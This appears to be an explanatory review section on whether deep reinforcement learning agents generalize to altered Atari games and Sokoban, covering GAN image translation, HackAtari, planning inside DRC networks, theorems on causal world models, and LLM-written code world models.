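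Gamrian and Goldberg (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, tested a much more experienced agent. They trained A3C on the Atari version of Breakout for 43 million frames, until it scored 302 points. Then they changed only the picture, in ways that did not affect the ball. The agent scored 3 points with an extra rectangle in the background, 0 with a square that moved between three places, 2 with green lines across the background, and 0 with diagonal lines on the left side.

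Gamrian and Goldberg tried several standard ways of fine-tuning the trained network on the altered games, and at best these took as long as training a new one from scratch. With the extra rectangle, new agents reliably passed 300 points, while agents that started from the trained network struggled to pass 200 in the same time.

They then kept the agent's policy the same and changed the images it saw. They collected images from the original game and each altered one, and used them to train a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN contains one network that produces images and another that tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. This one learned to turn a frame of the altered game into a matching frame of the original. Because it had no matched pairs to learn from, they trained it so that translating an image into the other game's style and back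 would return the same image. During play, the agent saw only the translated frames, and it scored 362, 300, 300 and 338 on the altered games.

The translations sometimes lost the ball or smudged the bricks, but they were good enough. The researchers also used the game score to choose which version of the GAN to keep, so the results may be slightly inflated. The experiment was a way to find out which part of the agent had failed. It was not strict zero-shot transfer, since the GAN needed 100,000 frames from each new game.

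Gamrian and Goldberg's results strongly support Vicarious's first claim, that trained deep RL agents can fail when a game changes slightly. Their agent had over 200 times as much training as Vicarious's. It had a known score on the original game and lost almost all of that score when irrelevant shapes appeared. But the failure was in perception. The agent still had a policy that could play the game well, but it couldn't recognize when to use it, which fits Vicarious's description of "brittle cues". The results don't show whether the agent had learned anything about how the game works, because a purely reactive policy would also recover once the familiar image came back.

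Schema Networks rely on a separate vision system to identify objects, so a rectangle in the background would leave them unaffected only if that system ignored it. If the system labeled the rectangle as a brick, the planner would try to hit it.

The researchers found a similar failure in Road Fighter, a Nintendo driving game whose levels have the same rules but different backgrounds and road widths. A close relative of A3C scored over 10,000 on the first level and 0 on each of the next three. Translating the images raised these scores to 5,350, 5,350 and 2,050. They stayed below the first level's score partly because the GAN sometimes failed to draw other cars, and the agent then crashed into them.

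Vicarious's variants differ from Gamrian and Goldberg's Breakout games, where the added shapes never change the best move, so restoring the old picture is enough. In Middle Wall, the wall stops the ball. If a GAN erased the wall, the agent would keep aiming at bricks it couldn't reach. The agent needs a new policy, which a model-free agent can't work out without more training. A3C's scores with entity information are consistent with this, since labeling the objects helped it reach the ball but not aim around a wall.

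## Have later results supported the critique?

Later experiments have confirmed that deep RL agents often play altered games badly, even when the alteration makes the game easier. Vicarious's explanation has held up less well. Model-free agents have learned to solve puzzles they had never seen, and researchers have found that one of these agents represents plans internally.

### Walls and tunnels

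The psychologist Gary Marcus used the Breakout failures in a broader critique of deep learning. A widely circulated video showed DQN digging a tunnel through the side of the wall, so that the ball bounced behind it and quickly destroyed many bricks, and claimed that the program "realizes" this is the best technique. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, replied that DQN had no concept of a wall or a tunnel and had only learned what to do in particular situations. His main evidence was A3C's trouble with a raised paddle and an added wall. He also reported similar results in a slalom game from his own company, Geometric Intelligence.

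This evidence was indirect, since A3C was not the agent in the video and Vicarious had not tested tunnels. Marcus also pointed out that Schema Networks could handle several versions of Breakout but apparently lacked DQN's ability to learn many different games.

In *TOYBOX*, Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) tested tunnels in Breakout directly. They used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games that a researcher can pause, edit and restart. They trained two agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular model-free method, one for 10 million steps and the other for 50 million. The agent trained for longer averaged 777 points out of a possible 864. In each test, an agent had one life and the equivalent of four minutes of play, and the researchers ran 30 trials.

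One test launched the ball at angles the agent might never have seen in training. The 50-million-step agent cleared the level at least once from every angle except horizontal, where the ball never comes down. It was less reliable with vertical launches, because it sometimes bounced the ball straight up and down without making progress.

For the tunnel test, the researchers removed all but one brick from a column, so one hit would open a path to the top. An agent that understood tunnels should have aimed for that brick wherever the column was. Instead, the 50-million-step agent kept hitting the ball towards the center, and the 10-million-step agent kept hitting it towards the right. The median time to hit the brick ranged from 17 to 400 steps, depending on its position. In a later paper also called *TOYBOX*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) reached the same conclusions about angles and tunnels.

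Vicarious had found a similar split, since labeling the objects helped A3C reach the ball but not aim it. A likely reason is that ordinary play brings the ball down at many angles but always starts with a full wall. One habitual tunnel is enough to score well, so training does little to teach the agent to dig others. Marcus was right that digging a tunnel didn't show an understanding of tunnels, but these tests covered only two agents, both trained on a single layout.

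*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) reports that some well-trained Breakout agents could dig tunnels but no longer pressed "fire" to launch a new ball after losing one. They had learned to press it early in training, when they often lost the ball, but forgot as this became rare.

### Easier versions of Atari games

An agent may fail on an altered game simply because the change made the game harder. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tried to rule this out by making games easier. Their test suite, HackAtari, changes values in a game's memory while the game runs, and includes more than 220 variations. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one variation stops all the cars. In Frostbite, another lines up the ice floes and holds them still. A Space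 Invaders variation moves the shields sideways by one or three pixels, which many players would not notice.

The researchers tested DQN, three of its descendants, PPO and IMPALA, a model-free method that collects experience from many copies of a game at once. Each agent had trained on 200 million frames of the original game. About 130 people took part online, and each practiced one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15.

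People's scores rose on 13 of the 15 altered games. They fell slightly on Bank Heist and more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. IMPALA was the most robust of the deep RL agents, but it lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games.

These numbers probably overstate how often agents fail, because Delfosse and colleagues chose variations that most agents had already done badly on and that they expected people to do well on. The people could also keep learning during the altered game, while the agents' policies were fixed. IMPALA's original scores were so high that it still averaged above expert human level on the altered versions of a wider set of 17 games. Still, the drops are hard to explain if the agents had learned the games as people do, since stopping the traffic should not make it harder to cross a road.

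The clearest evidence of what goes wrong comes from Pong. The opponent's paddle normally follows the ball up and down, and earlier research had found that agents use the paddle's position to work out where the ball is. When researchers hide the opponent or change how it moves, the agents play worse, even though the ball is still visible. The paddle's position is an example of the "brittle cues" that Vicarious had blamed for such failures.

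HackAtari is also relevant to Vicarious's recommendation that agents represent objects explicitly. Delfosse and colleagues tested several agents that used PPO but received either information about objects or images with the background removed. Color changes barely affected these agents. The best of them, SCoBots, which chooses actions with decision trees, lost less than 30% of its performance on 9 of the 15 games. But most rule changes still caused large losses in all the object-based agents.

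Object representations therefore helped but were not enough. Vicarious could reply that these agents still lacked causal rules and a planner. HackAtari can't settle whether those would have helped, because it tested no agent with a learned world model. Such an agent would still be vulnerable to some variations. If it had learned that cars always move, it would mispredict a road full of stopped cars until it revised its rules.

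### Sokoban without a built-in model

The strongest evidence against Vicarious's explanation comes from Sokoban, a game that the company itself put forward. The player pushes boxes around a small warehouse and onto targets, and has to think ahead because a bad push can make the puzzle impossible to finish. Vicarious wrote that an algorithm could solve new Sokoban puzzles only "by truly modeling the game dynamics". It showed a Schema Network trained on small puzzles solving larger ones, but gave no success rate.

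In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a model-free agent on 900,000 Sokoban puzzles. Their network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has a memory arranged as a grid, with each part corresponding to a part of the board. The main version has three layers and processes the board three times before each move. The researchers gave it no rules, simulator or search procedure.

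After a billion steps of training, DRC solved 99% of unseen test puzzles. An ordinary convolutional network, the kind typically used for images, solved 92%. Imagination-Augmented Agents (I2A), which does run simulations with a model of the game, solved 84% in the same comparison. DRC had trained on puzzles with four boxes, and its success rate fell by only 3.5 percentage points on puzzles with seven.

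The variety of training puzzles mattered. When Guez and colleagues trained DRC on only 10,000 puzzles, it did 6.5 percentage points worse on new puzzles than on the ones it had practiced. For a smaller version of the network, the gap was 33.5 points. With only 1,000 training puzzles, the networks did badly even on the puzzles they had practiced. These results fit the suspicion that A3C failed on altered Breakout partly because it had trained on a single layout.

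Guez and colleagues also found that making DRC wait for up to ten steps at the start of a puzzle raised its success rate on medium-difficulty puzzles by about 5%. A fixed table of reactions would not benefit from waiting. But this evidence came only from behavior, and the network might have been doing something other than planning.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DRC network for 250 million steps on the same collection of puzzles, with the board given as symbols instead of pixels. They then trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to read from the network's memory of each square the direction from which the agent would next enter that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar probes that saw only the board, which suggests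 that the network had worked out this information itself.

Together, the predictions for all the squares formed routes from boxes to targets. The network built these routes over several rounds of processing, extending some forward from a box and others backward from a target. In some puzzles, it replaced a short, blocked route with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent wait, the routes predicted its later actions more accurately.

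Bush and colleagues then changed the plans by adding signals to the network's memory. In puzzles with a short route and a long one, the signals marked the short route as unused and pointed to the long one. When the routes were for the agent's own movement, adding the signals to the last layer made it take the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random signals of similar strength. When the routes were for pushing a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The network was therefore using these plans to choose its moves. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports signs of a similar plan in a DRC network with only one layer and one round of processing, though that network seemed to plan only a short way ahead.

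Vicarious may still have been right that solving new Sokoban puzzles requires some model of the game, but it was wrong to suppose that a model-free agent couldn't form one. "Model-free" describes how people design and train an agent, and the agent's network can still learn to make predictions on its own. DRC appears to search both forward and backward, as Vicarious said an algorithm would have to.

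DRC's success doesn't mean that A3C was planning in Breakout. DRC trained on hundreds of thousands of different puzzles, with a network well suited to a grid, in a game where players do badly if they don't think ahead. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in another type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The Schema Network also learned from only a few small puzzles, so DRC's success doesn't reduce the Schema Network's advantage in learning from little data.

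### Do general agents need a causal model?

Two theorems support the idea that sufficiently general agents must learn a model of how their world works, but neither implies that designers have to build that model in.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, considered an agent that makes a decision in an environment of variables that cause one another. Someone intervenes on the environment, for instance by fixing a variable or adding noise to it, and tells the agent what changed. The agent must then choose well without retraining. Its regret is how far its expected result falls short of the best possible one. Richens and Everitt proved that if regret is zero for every such intervention and every random mixture of them, the agent's choices reveal the complete causal model of everything that affects its success. If regret is small, the choices reveal an approximate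 model, which may miss weak causes.

The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose that decision X is better by an amount x after one intervention, and decision Y is better by y after another. If the intervention that favors X happens with probability p and the other happens the rest of the time, an ideal agent switches from Y to X when

p·x = (1 − p)·y

Finding the switching point gives the ratio of x to y. Repeating this with many interventions can show which variables cause which, and how strongly.

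The theorem makes demanding assumptions. The agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, and some changes must alter the best decision. The theorem holds for almost all environments but not for a few finely balanced ones. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, which excludes Breakout, where moving the paddle changes where the ball goes. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, later proved a version for agents whose actions affect their environment.

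Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent sees all of it, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal may consist of up to n steps that the agent has to achieve in order. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. For n greater than 1, the agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

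|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

P is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state, so these probabilities together make up a world model. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n is 51 and about 0.03 when n is 501. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore contain a more accurate model.

Richens and colleagues extract the model by offering the agent a choice between two goals it can't achieve together. For example, it might have to bet on whether an action will produce a certain result more than 30 times in 100 tries, or at most 30. By changing the number 30 and seeing when the agent switches its bet, they can estimate the probability of that result. They tried a version of this method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. It recovered the probabilities with a low average error,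 even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

They also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no such model. The theorem applies to agents that are already general, and A3C learned to pursue one goal in one game, so the theorem doesn't imply that A3C had such a model.

Vicarious's tests are closer to the 2024 theorem, because they mostly changed the environment and kept the goal. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals. That supports Vicarious's view that broad generalization and causal understanding go together. But both theorems apply whatever the agent's design or training, so a neural network could meet their conditions without explicit rules. They also show only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent plans with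 it. Testing for planning takes experiments like those of Bush and colleagues.

Designers may still prefer an explicit model. Richens and colleagues argue that if an agent has to learn a model anyway, there is less reason to avoid building agents around one. People can also inspect an explicit model and plan with it directly.

### Rules written as code

Explicit models have since returned in the form of code. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues used a large language model to write the rules of a game as a Python program. Their co-authors Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla and Xinghua Lou had also worked on the Schema Networks paper at Vicarious, and were at Google DeepMind by 2025.

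The language model receives a written description of the game and records of a few games played at random. It writes a program whose functions list the legal moves, update the state and give the rewards. The system checks the program against every recorded move and returns any errors to the language model, which tries again until the program passes or the budget runs out. To play, the system runs Monte Carlo tree search on the finished program. For games with hidden information, such as an opponent's cards, the language model also writes code that guesses the hidden state from what the player has seen.

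Lehrach and colleagues tested this on ten games, including four they invented so that the language model could not have seen them before. In nine of the ten, their system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading language model of the time, which chose its moves directly. The programs can represent dice rolls and card deals, which the Schema Network's learning algorithm could not handle.

The results support Vicarious's preference for explicit rules and planning, since this combination did at least as well as direct play in almost every game. But a deep neural network wrote the rules, using a written description and what it had learned in training, whereas a Schema Network had to learn its rules from play alone.

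Like a Schema Network, a language model can produce rules that fit the data but are wrong. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) examined the check that Lehrach and colleagues use, accuracy on randomly played games, and found that a program can pass it without being good enough to play with. A rare rule may matter in situations that random players seldom reach but a strong opponent reaches often.

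### Learning a new game while playing it

General-purpose AI models can now learn some unfamiliar games as they play. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is a set of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things.

Vicarious tested zero-shot transfer, in which A3C couldn't learn from its mistakes, however long it played. But a model playing ARC-AGI-3 can try an action, see what happens and change its approach, and it brings knowledge from very broad training. Its score therefore measures how well it learns a new game during play, and a high score doesn't show that a policy trained on a single game would still work if that game changed.

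Success at unfamiliar games is evidence against any claim that neural networks can't adapt to them, but it doesn't show how they adapt. A model might write down explicit rules and test them, or it might rely on predictions inside the network that nobody has yet decoded.
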